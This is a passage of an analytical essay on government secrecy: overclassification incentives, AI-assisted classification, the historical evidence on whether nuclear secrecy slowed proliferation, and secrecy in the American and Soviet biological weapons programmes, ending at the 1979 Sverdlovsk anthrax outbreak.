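Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, has tried to replace guesses with machine learning. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), he and Renato Rocha Souza, Flavio Coelho and Rohan Shah trained algorithms on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. The cables were public by then but still carried their original classification markings. The algorithms learned to associate secrecy with features such as military operations, negotiations and messages between senior people. They could identify 90 per cent of the classified cables while wrongly flagging fewer than 11 per cent of the others.

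If 200 cables in a batch of 1,000 were classified, an algorithm with those error rates would find 180 of them, miss 20, and flag up to 88 that officials had left unclassified. Officials evidently did not apply one consistent standard. When Connelly and his colleagues read cables on which the algorithm and officials disagreed, they found many that officials seemed to have marked too highly and others that seemed to have needed more protection.

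The method cannot show what officials should have classified. An algorithm trained on officials' markings learns their habits, so if they classified every cable about a harmless subject, it will treat that subject as secret too. The most sensitive papers were also missing from the public collection. Connelly's results are therefore good evidence that officials classified inconsistently, but they do not show how often officials overclassified.

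### Why officials mark too much

An official who has written a page must decide whether to mark it as classified. Let *p* be the chance that leaving it unmarked will cause trouble, *L* the harm to the official from that trouble, and *c* the harm to the official from marking a harmless page. Marking is the safer choice for the official when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*).

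If a needless marking and a leak are equally bad for the official, it makes sense to mark a page as classified when trouble is more likely than not. If a needless marking is only a hundredth as bad as a leak, the threshold drops to about 1 per cent. If a needless marking has no consequences for the official, it makes sense to mark the page whenever there is any doubt.

The last case is close to how the system works. Someone who leaves a real secret unmarked may lose their clearance or career. The executive order also provides penalties for classifying information improperly and tells officials not to classify when they have significant doubt, but agencies hardly ever punish anyone for overclassifying. Cleared readers may challenge a marking, but in fiscal 2024 the appeals panel received only one such challenge and upheld the agency's decision. Moynihan argued that agencies also hoard secrets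 as assets, but even public-spirited people would overclassify under these rules.

Some imbalance is right. A 1 per cent chance of revealing where a missile submarine is hiding would justify classifying a document. But officials face much the same personal risks when deciding whether to classify a routine trip report, and the people who lose from secrecy, such as voters and historians, cannot increase *c*.

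In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Harper proposes to change this by fining the senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and rewarding staff who successfully challenge markings. The rewards look easier to introduce, because fines require a measure of overclassification, which nobody has. Harper also wants every agency to spend 10 per cent of its classification costs on declassification, which would first require reliable cost figures. He therefore asks for standard definitions and public audits. An earlier call for reform came in 1997, when the commission that Moynihan chaired urged Congress to regulate classification by statute and require a demonstrable need for each secret, but Congress largely ignored it.

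### Reforms and setbacks in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon now hopes that software can make some of these decisions. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the deputy defence secretary ordered a trial of an Air Force system called ACME in October 2026. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions. According to the order, outdated procedures have led to wrong classifications and eroded public trust. The Air Force had earlier complained of frequent overclassification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. By late November the department was rolling the system out, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

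Software could apply one standard to similar documents, which Connelly's work suggests officials fail to do. It might also give officials some protection from blame when they leave a page unmarked on its advice, but an official who overruled it to release something would take an even greater personal risk than before. Much depends on whether the software's designers treat past markings as correct.

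AI can speed up the release of records. By June 2024 the State Department had used it to help review 450,000 old cables, more than it thought human reviewers could handle. Josh Wallin, a defence analyst whom Lawrence quotes, warned that AI could also spread mistakes faster, and that an enemy could piece together a secret from many releases that are harmless on their own.

While one part of the Pentagon complained of overclassification, another asked Congress in June 2026 for power to withhold unclassified records. The request is in a file of legislative proposals that opens with the Department of Defense's *Authority to Retain Certain Military Technicians Who Lose Dual Status*. It covers controlled unclassified information, which agencies must handle carefully even though it does not meet the test for classification. The defence secretary could exempt such information from the Freedom of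 Information Act after determining in writing that it would reveal exploitable vulnerabilities and that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the harm.

The Pentagon's request responds to a real problem. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use an existing exemption to withhold information about where it stored explosives, as Roll Call's *Pentagon renews effort to withhold more unclassified records* (2021) explains. The Department of Defense argues that a single rule would make decisions more consistent. Its proposal would also require the secretary to weigh the public interest, which the ordinary test for classification does not.

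But the secretary would weigh disclosure against harm "to the Department of Defense". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency* points out that the new label would lack two limits on classification: the ban on using it to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, and the expectation that secrets expire. The department already grants fewer than 17 per cent of information requests in full. In the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department's proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026), dozens of groups replied that the department can classify anything truly dangerous, and that the label covers things like safety reports on military housing.

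Congress has turned down similar requests before, but the coalition feared it might attach this one to the annual defence bill. According to the watchdog group POGO, the House and Senate were about to reconcile their versions of that bill in mid-September 2026. The Pentagon had meanwhile stopped issuing public reports on its weapons tests (Terrill 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Officials justified the cuts to the testing office as a way to save money. Both changes would leave the public knowing less, but neither would appear in a count of classified documents.

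### Secrets that concern human survival

Very little of this material bears on whether humanity survives. Most classified pages concern matters such as diplomacy, intelligence reports, equipment and military operations, and no official statistic separately counts the few that deal with nuclear war or biological weapons. The government could release nine-tenths of its secrets and still withhold every war plan. The Joint Chiefs' estimate of 212 million deaths took up only part of one report, but the public learned more from it about a threat to the species than it could from millions of forwarded emails.

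The volume of classified material delays the release of important papers, because they sit in the same queues as trivial ones. Reformers do not necessarily put the gravest dangers first, either. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) gives priority to two sets of records about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and describes a briefing on unidentified objects in American airspace, but it mentions no nuclear or biological records. The board, which advises the president and Congress, has good reasons for its choice, since victims' families have waited nearly 25 years. But a programme based on public demand will tend to overlook dangers the public has never heard about.

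The size of the American nuclear stockpile is a better test of whether secrecy about these dangers is necessary. It is one number, any voter can understand it, and the government has repeatedly changed its mind about releasing it. When the Obama administration decided to publish the current total in 2010, the Federation of American Scientists (2010) called the figure probably the most significant number in national security policy. The group wrote that earlier releases had covered only the years to 1961, though according to its later article, *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*, a 1994 release gave figures up to that year.

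The Trump administration stopped publishing the number of US nuclear warheads in 2019. The Biden administration resumed publication in 2021, refused requests for the next three years' figures, and then released them all in 2024. TWZ's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed* puts the September 2023 total at 3,748, 88 per cent below the 1967 peak. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Estimated Global Nuclear Warhead Inventories, 2026*, call the 2024 release a brief victory and list no later release, so the United States appears to have stopped publishing again.

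Officials who want to keep the number secret can argue that the United States got nothing in return for publishing it. TWZ doubted that Russia or China would follow the American example, and both have become more threatening since 2010. Those changes could justify a new policy, but they do not easily explain why one administration released the number, withheld it and released it again within four years. If publishing the totals for 2010 to 2017 had done serious damage, later officials probably would not have published more.

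Disclosure also let outsiders correct the government. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists noticed that the official chart released in 2024 left out a fall of 1,096 warheads between 2012 and 2018, making the stockpile look larger than it was. But a complete and accurate total still leaves out most of what people in other countries would need to know, including how many of the 3,748 warheads the United States would use in a war, which cities they would burn, and how many deaths its planners now expect.

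## Whether nuclear secrecy slowed the spread of the bomb

The main justification for nuclear secrecy is that it stops foreign governments from learning how to make the weapons, or at least delays them. This does not apply to every secret, since knowing how many warheads the United States owns does not help anyone build one. The delay is also hard to measure, and the best-known evidence covers only one stage of building a bomb.

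### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1950s American analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons. After France tested a bomb in 1960, they began to talk about the "Nth country problem", meaning that an unknown number of states might follow. In the spring of 1964 managers at the Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists who knew nothing secret about nuclear weapons to design a bomb from public sources, to learn how hard the design work would be for such a state.

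The National Security Archive (2025) has published the records released so far. The laboratory began with two recent PhDs, David Pipkorn from the University of Illinois and David Dobson from Berkeley. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year for a regular job at the laboratory. Their bomb had to have a "militarily significant" yield, so that a small nation with a few of them could change its relations with other countries. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to stay away from anything classified. They still needed clearances, because whatever they wrote down would be classified from the start. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's raised eyebrows might reveal something.

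The project took three years and about three person-years of labour. The physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb the United States had dropped on Japan, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two laboratory reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. In April 1967 the design went through a "hypothetical test" on paper.

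James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the final report, told officials in later briefings that the experiment had been a success. A State Department memorandum called the result a "workable nuclear weapons design". Dobson recalled Frank telling the two of them that their bomb would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, was not convinced. He cited surviving fragments of Eby and Germain's critique, in which they reported that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. He guessed that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. The records released in 2025 make it clearer that Livermore considered the experiment a success, but the Department of Energy still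 redacted the conclusions about whether the design was practical.

Both judgements could be right, since the bomb might have worked even though its designers had no good reason to be sure that it would. That uncertainty would be a serious problem for a government relying on a few untested weapons to deter an enemy. The physicists themselves thought their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

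The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment were also unusually able. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American PhD physicists. But their computers were weak by today's standards. Wellerstein told Gizmodo, for *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, that any modern desktop would far outperform them. The three also knew from the start that a bomb could work, which secrecy could no longer hide from anyone. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Groves's 1945 testimony that "the big secret" was that the bomb had gone off at all.

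The experiment left out most of the work of making a bomb. Its participants did not have to produce plutonium, manufacture parts, or assemble and explode anything. They assumed their imaginary country had the necessary factories. An appendix to their report lists plutonium as the main expense. The plants would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including wages for several hundred people. Burr and the National Security Archive consider access to such material the most important barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

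A design secret can be very hard to work out and still do little to delay a bomb, because a state can work on the design and produce the fissile material at the same time. The bomb is ready when the slower of the two is finished. If the design takes three years and the material six, a leak that cuts the design work to one year does not bring the bomb any closer, while a leak that cuts production of the material to four years brings it two years closer.

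The Department of Energy has withheld even the list of public books and articles that the physicists read. Wellerstein called the heavy deletions silly, because the point of the experiment was that this kind of secrecy would not stop a determined country. The department has some reason to withhold the list, though, since the physicists spent part of their three years finding out which publications mattered, and the list would spare someone else that work.

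### The hydrogen bomb in a magazine

In 1979, the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Its lawyers accepted that some of the information was public, but claimed that Morland had combined it in a new way and that the article contained a core of unpublished facts. Hans Bethe, who had written about the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American* in 1950, supported the government in an affidavit. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the material and that other nations already had it or could get it.

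In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) sided with the government. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized nation "by-pass blind alleys". He cited French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, a mistake nobody else noticed for about a year. He also reasoned that the information could not be as easy to obtain as the magazine claimed, because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one. Even if others were bound to succeed eventually, he wrote, time could be very important.

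Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, while wrongly allowing it could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no plausible reason why citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren's comparison leaves out how likely each mistake was to cause the harm he feared. Blocking the article was certain to restrict the press, whereas annihilation would have required a series of unlikely events, starting with a government that had everything it needed for a hydrogen bomb except Morland's explanation. A very small chance of an enormous harm can still justify a restriction, but whether it does depends heavily on the size of that chance, which Warren did not estimate.

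The injunction failed within months. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, the Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, later explained the design in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. The Federation of American Scientists, which had not favoured publication, later described the article as broadly conceptual and wrong in places.

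Since then, India has claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb, in 1998, and North Korea tested what it called one in 2017. Nobody has traced either to the magazine, and a letter in Western Washington University's *Does Censorship Make Us Safer?* argues that no evidence shows anyone built a bomb because of *The Progressive*. This is reassuring but not a strong test, because only a state that already had ordinary atomic bombs could have used the article. Very few such states have existed, and none would have announced that it had learned something from an American magazine.

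The case provides better evidence about whether the secret could be contained. After the government sued, several people showed that they could work out the secret from public sources, either because they had no access to it or without using the access they had. They also learned from the lawsuit that Morland was on the right track.

### What stolen secrets were worth

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb closely modelled on it in August 1949. Estimates of how much time, if any, Fuchs saved the Soviet project are also estimates of how long better secrecy could have delayed it.

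Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project are fairly similar. In 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, put the saving at one to two years, according to a newspaper report headed *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that the historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, believes stolen secrets cut months or even years from the project. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together.

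Estimates of how much time the Soviet Union saved by copying the American bomb all depend on a judgement about how long its scientists would have needed on their own. The best clue is that they tested a bomb of their own design in 1951. Waiting for that design would have delayed their first test by two years, but copying probably saved them less time than that, because they would have worked harder on their own design if they had not had an American one to copy.

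Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, told a senior official that espionage had let his team bypass many laborious stages. In his interview with D'Agostino, Wellerstein explained that Soviet scientists used Fuchs's data to coordinate their research and check their own results, rather than simply following it as instructions. They were also short of uranium. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they could not obtain nearly enough during the war to build an experimental reactor like Enrico Fermi's in Chicago. If the uranium supply limited how fast the project could move, a stolen design saved less time than it would have saved a country with plenty of ore.

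Perfect secrecy might therefore have postponed the Soviet bomb until 1950 or 1951. Diplomats could probably have done little with the extra time, since the talks on international control had already failed. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of the spies thought an American monopoly was the greater danger and hoped that a quick balance of terror would prevent a Western attack. A longer monopoly would clearly have served American interests, but it is less clear that it would have benefited everyone.

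By ending the wartime exchange of information, American secrecy may also have encouraged Britain to build its own bomb. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and took a great deal of knowledge home with them, so Britain could manage without American cooperation.

### Why later projects did worse

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that bomb projects became slower as more information came out. If information had been the main obstacle, they should have become faster. Hymans examined 17 projects that began with a definite decision to pursue a nuclear explosive, leaving out states that only explored the idea. For the successful projects, he counted the years from that decision to the first successful test or, if there was no test, to a usable weapon.

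| Projects begun | Succeeded (years taken) | Abandoned (years spent) | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1942 to 1964 | United States (3), Soviet Union (4), Britain (6), France (6), China (9), India (10), Israel (15) | None | None |
| 1970 to 2001 | South Africa (5), Pakistan (18), North Korea (29) | Syria (6), South Korea (8), Iraq (9), Brazil (12), Yugoslavia (13), Libya (33) | Iran (26 when Hymans wrote) |

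All seven of the early projects succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones did, and those three took about 17 years on average. Luck is unlikely to explain the drop in the success rate. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 17 projects, the chance of all seven early ones succeeding would have been about 1 in 160. The longer average is much less certain, because it comes from just three countries, and South Africa needed less time than Britain or France.

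Some of the dates are also debatable. Many historians think Israel had a usable weapon by 1967, which would cut its figure from 15 years to 9. Many analysts believe Pakistan could have assembled a bomb several years before 1990. Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable because governments hide their nuclear work, but he adds that other scholars' lists show the same trend.

In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans argues that scientists and engineers build bombs efficiently when their political leaders respect their judgement and let them control their own work. The early projects mostly took place in states whose institutions discouraged leaders from interfering in technical decisions. Many later ones took place under rulers who could interfere freely and often did. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any of the highly enriched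 uranium that bombs require. Money does not explain why some projects failed, since the countries that failed were richer on average than those that succeeded.

Mao's China looks like a counterexample, because it was poor and chaotic but built a bomb in nine years. Hymans replies that the head of the project, General Nie Rongzhen, protected his experts from politics. "As a manager, I am a servant," Nie liked to say. The bomb was ready in 1964, two years before the Cultural Revolution sent many scientists to work on farms.

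Management probably explains only part of the record of later nuclear projects. South Korea gave up its project under American pressure, and Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. Hymans argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves limited credit, because inspections were feeble until the early 1990s and both inspectors and Western intelligence agencies missed the size of Iraq's programme. But several countries with excellent scientists and orderly institutions, such as Sweden and Japan, decided not to build the bomb, and the treaty and American alliances may have influenced them. If so, the countries that still tried were a less capable group that was always likely to do badly.

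None of this is evidence that secrecy slowed the spread of the bomb, but it does not rule that out. The original scientific secrets were largely public by the time the later projects failed, so their release did not make the bomb easy to build. It may still have helped those projects a little.

Hymans also sees a benefit in openness that defenders of secrecy tend to overlook. Many of the scientists President Tito ordered to produce a bomb for Yugoslavia had trained at Western nuclear laboratories. They had gained potentially dangerous knowledge there, but they had also learned that they could have better careers abroad and that many leading physicists loathed nuclear weapons. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers left the country. The physicist Ivan Supek stayed in touch with Western colleagues and campaigned against the bomb. Hymans asks whether Supek would have campaigned if the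 West had shunned him because of his nationality.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

In a 1995 article, the sociologists of science Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi gave another reason why published information helps less than one might expect. They argued that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Some of this skill is manual, such as making and assembling difficult materials, and some is judgement. Designers have to decide whether a calculation is good enough to trust, and they learn how from senior colleagues' criticism and from seeing which predictions fail in tests.

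MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the skill of making nuclear weapons exists only in communities of practitioners, the world could partly "uninvent" the weapons by letting those communities disperse. The documents would survive, but later generations would have to relearn how to apply what they say.

The early record gives the argument some support. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's information and Britain had its own veterans of Los Alamos, yet both took longer than the American project, but they also had fewer resources and were recovering from a ruinous war. The Livermore experiment seems to count against the argument because its physicists had no contact with experienced designers, but they never had to build anything, and Eby and Germain's doubts were about the kind of judgement that designers learn from practice. Frank himself told his audiences that official blueprints would convey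 some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

Tacit knowledge makes some secrecy unnecessary, because a skill that nobody can write down does not leak in a document. It also means governments should worry more about experienced people than about papers. Dean said in 1950 that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb. Fuchs was so valuable partly because he had worked on it himself.

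### Help from other governments

Governments have often chosen to share nuclear secrets with other states. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied "sensitive" nuclear assistance from 1951 to 2000, meaning help that contributes directly to a weapon, such as designs or plants for making bomb material. France gave such help to Israel, and China gave it to Pakistan. Kroenig found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

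Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) summarises one explanation for why states help others get the bomb. A nuclear-armed country is harder to coerce, so states that can threaten others militarily lose most when the bomb spreads. A state is more likely to help a country it could not dominate, especially one that shares its enemy. Economic motives seem to matter little. If this is right, American classification could never have controlled the spread of the most useful secrets, because France and China also had them and had their own reasons to pass them on.

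The article also quotes a summary of what some atomic insiders believe, which is that the bomb was invented only once and that spies, scientists and governments then spread it. If true, this would be the best historical argument for secrecy, because no later country would have shown how long it takes to build a bomb entirely alone. The claim is exaggerated, since several countries solved major problems themselves, but few did so without any foreign help.

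Civilian nuclear cooperation may also help spread the bomb. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one state promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. The recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk, and Fuhrmann concluded that no kind of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

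Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely to seek the bomb. Among countries that did seek it, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to get it. Miller accepts that such programmes add to a country's technical ability, but argues that they also attract foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

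The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because a country can sign many cooperation agreements without building a power station. Causation is also hard to establish in both. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to sign peaceful cooperation agreements, so the wish for a bomb may explain the agreements rather than result from them. Miller's result nevertheless suggests that sharing technology in return for inspections can sometimes do more to prevent a bomb than withholding the technology, because a country that builds everything itself has fewer foreigners watching.

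### The strongest case for secrecy

Defenders of secrecy can point to a theft with much longer-lasting consequences than Fuchs's. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to URENCO. This European consortium enriched uranium for power stations using centrifuges, which can also make material for bombs. In 1975 Khan took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers to Pakistan, which based its enrichment programme on them. He later sold equipment and designs to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

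Better security at the company Khan stole from might have delayed several countries' bomb projects. The designs he took were for producing bomb material, which is usually the slowest part of a project, so they probably helped Pakistan more than a bomb design would have.

Even so, Khan's customers got very different results. Libya bought a complete set of equipment for an enrichment plant and received blueprints for a bomb, but when it gave up the programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Iran, which had far more engineers, used Khan's technology as the starting point for a large industry. The secrets were most useful to countries that already had nearly enough expertise to do without them. R. Scott Kemp, a centrifuge specialist, went further in 2014 and argued that many states could develop a simple centrifuge with no foreign help.

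Slowing the spread of the bomb is valuable only if the extra time can be used. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the most charitable argument for secrecy was that it bought time for diplomacy. He said the argument wasn't crazy, but that evidence for it was hard to establish.

In Hymans's figures, the ten projects that began in or after 1970 lasted 159 years in total, and six of them ended without a bomb, or one for every 26 or 27 years of work. If that rate were constant, a rough estimate is that a secret that delayed a project by two years would give it about a 7 per cent chance of ending before it succeeded. That effect is small for any one country, but it could matter a great deal if it kept even one more state from getting the bomb. Five of the six abandoned projects had also lasted longer than the seven or so years that the early projects needed on average. If those five had been as quick,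 some would have finished before anyone could stop them.

The same calculation shows no benefit from secrecy before 1970, because none of the early projects failed, and it does not show that secrecy caused any of the later delays. Wellerstein thinks that one can rarely attribute success or failure to written information, and that politics, expense, treaties, allies, enemies and saboteurs explain much more. He thinks the secrets have some value, but much less than the system for protecting them implies.

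### Why the effect is so hard to isolate

The ideal way to measure the effect of secrecy would be to compare the actual world with a similar one in which governments published everything they knew about the bomb in 1945. No group of countries comes close to substituting for that other world, because published information reaches everybody.

Comparing periods does not solve the problem. The United States released a large amount of information on reactors in the mid-1950s under its Atoms for Peace programme, but it also sold reactors and trained foreign scientists. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the year that separates Hymans's two groups of projects. In the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls. American alliances protected countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb, and American officials threatened to withdraw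 that protection if they tried to build one. The treaty, the export controls and American policy towards allies could all have slowed the spread of weapons while information was becoming easier to find.

The two main ways of making bomb material offer a slightly better comparison. In 1955 the United States published much of the chemistry for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. A few years later it persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their work on uranium centrifuges. If secrecy made a large difference, the plutonium route should have become clearly easier. Hymans found that neither route had much of an advantage and that most countries tried both. But plutonium requires a reactor, which is hard to hide and easy to bomb, and this might have cancelled out the benefit of publication.

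Failures of secrecy are also easier to document than successes. Historians eventually find the spy, stolen drawing or magazine article behind a failure, but when secrecy succeeds, a government may judge the task too difficult and never start, leaving little evidence that secrecy had anything to do with it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. Secrecy may be part of the reason, but so may everything else governments did to prevent that outcome.

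### Principles, designs and know-how

Secrecy about general principles probably achieved the least. After Hiroshima every physicist knew that a bomb was possible, and by the 1960s three newcomers to weapons design could use public literature to produce a design that Livermore considered workable. Principles might be worth hiding for a short time while rivals are still making an elementary mistake, as when American scientists withheld wartime measurements of graphite. Trying to suppress them once they are public seems futile, and in the *Progressive* case it only encouraged more people to publish them.

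Secrecy about detailed designs and production methods is more likely to have slowed the spread of the bomb. Fuchs's information plausibly saved the Soviet Union a year or two, and Khan's may have saved Pakistan longer. The most valuable secrets of this kind concern how to make fissile material, and they help capable organisations far more than incapable ones. Governments therefore have good reason to protect them, even though they can expect a delay of years at best and an ally or rival may reveal the same information.

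Practical know-how is the greatest obstacle of the three, but classification adds little to it, because a country with every document would still have to train people and let them make mistakes. Not every dangerous technology presents this obstacle. Wellerstein gave the example of a computer virus, where anyone who obtains a copy of the code has the weapon.

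## Secrecy in biological weapons programmes

Most knowledge about dangerous diseases comes from open research in medicine and farming, so biology has no close equivalent of the secret of how to build an atomic bomb. Scientists have only occasionally held this research back, as when they paused some gene-splicing experiments around the Asilomar conference of 1975. Governments that wanted germ weapons therefore had fewer basic facts to hide than nuclear states did, and they mostly hid the programmes themselves.

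### The American programme and its end

The US Army began developing biological weapons in 1943. The government acknowledged the work in 1946 and then released little more about it. In 1956 the National Security Council secretly dropped the policy of using such weapons only in retaliation. The Army also tested the country's vulnerability by releasing bacteria it believed harmless over San Francisco and other places. It did not tell residents, so they could not object. In 1977 the Army told the Senate that it had carried out 239 open-air tests.

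Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned about the programme in 1963, while working with a security clearance for the government's arms control agency. When he visited Fort Detrick, the programme's headquarters, an officer told him that germ weapons were attractive because they cost much less than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a reason to give them up, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and developing a cheap substitute would mainly help poorer countries to threaten it.

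Meselson could make this argument in public without revealing secrets. In 1967 about 5,000 scientists signed a petition asking President Johnson to review the policy, but it had little effect. The next year thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and the Army at first denied responsibility. The accident drew attention to the biological weapons programme as well as the chemical one. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, began questioning the Army and publicising its answers.

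President Nixon ordered a review in May 1969. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, was a friend of Meselson's from Harvard. That September, Meselson privately circulated a paper on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using poison gas and germs in war, according to the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. Inside the government, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons, while the defence secretary and a panel of science advisers favoured ending the programme. Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November, just as 25 years of work had succeeded, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the programme. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years and kept only defensive research.

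When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he told the public that mankind already held too many of the "seeds of its own destruction". His speechwriter William Safire recalled him reasoning in private that if anyone used germs against the United States, the country would respond with nuclear weapons. The private argument concerned only national security, but it led to the same decision as the public one.

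Under Nixon, a small group meeting in secret chose to give up germ weapons, a case of restraint that critics of closed decision-making have to explain. Public pressure helped to put the question on the agenda, and an outsider's arguments reached the group because one of its members knew him. Giving up germ weapons was also easy compared with changing the nuclear war plan. No branch of the armed forces depended on them, and Nixon was under attack for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, though he did not give those up.

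### A weapons programme behind a civilian front

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins that have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as well as weapons designed to spread them, but it has no inspectors to check compliance.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which was nominally a civilian organisation making medicines and vaccines but developed weapons with military money. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reports that the Soviet effort employed tens of thousands of people and had entire cities of its own. Managers told many staff that the work was defensive, and Soviet diplomats who defended their country's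 record often did not know the truth.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private but did not tell their own citizens, partly because they did not want to weaken a reformer during arms talks. Their silence may have been wise, but for a time all three governments hid the largest known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention from the public.

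Secrecy may also have made the Soviet weapons worse. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that practical skill matters as much in biological weapons work as in nuclear work, and that covert programmes lose some of it by separating people who need to learn from one another. If she is right, concealment slows the progress of a government that breaks the treaty, though the Soviet programme shows that a rich state can continue despite this.

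### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat, put up posters warning people about it, and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints on roads into the city. American agencies suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk.

Meselson asked for years to send independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. His 1986 memorandum *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* describes how he renewed the request through the head of the Pugwash Conferences, which bring together scientists from rival countries. In 1988 Soviet physicians came to the United States and reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 skin infections, with 64 deaths. Meselson and several colleagues thought their account plausible but wanted more evidence.

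Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues did not reach Sverdlovsk to investigate the 1979 anthrax outbreak until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that local medical officials said the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources.

| Source | What it provided |
| --- | --- |
| A government list for compensating families, compiled from KGB records | Names and addresses of 68 people who died |
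| Interviews at home | Movements of 43 of the dead and 9 survivors |
| Graves in a separate part of a city cemetery | 66 markers, 61 of them with names on the list |
| Pathologists' notes | Findings from 42 autopsies |

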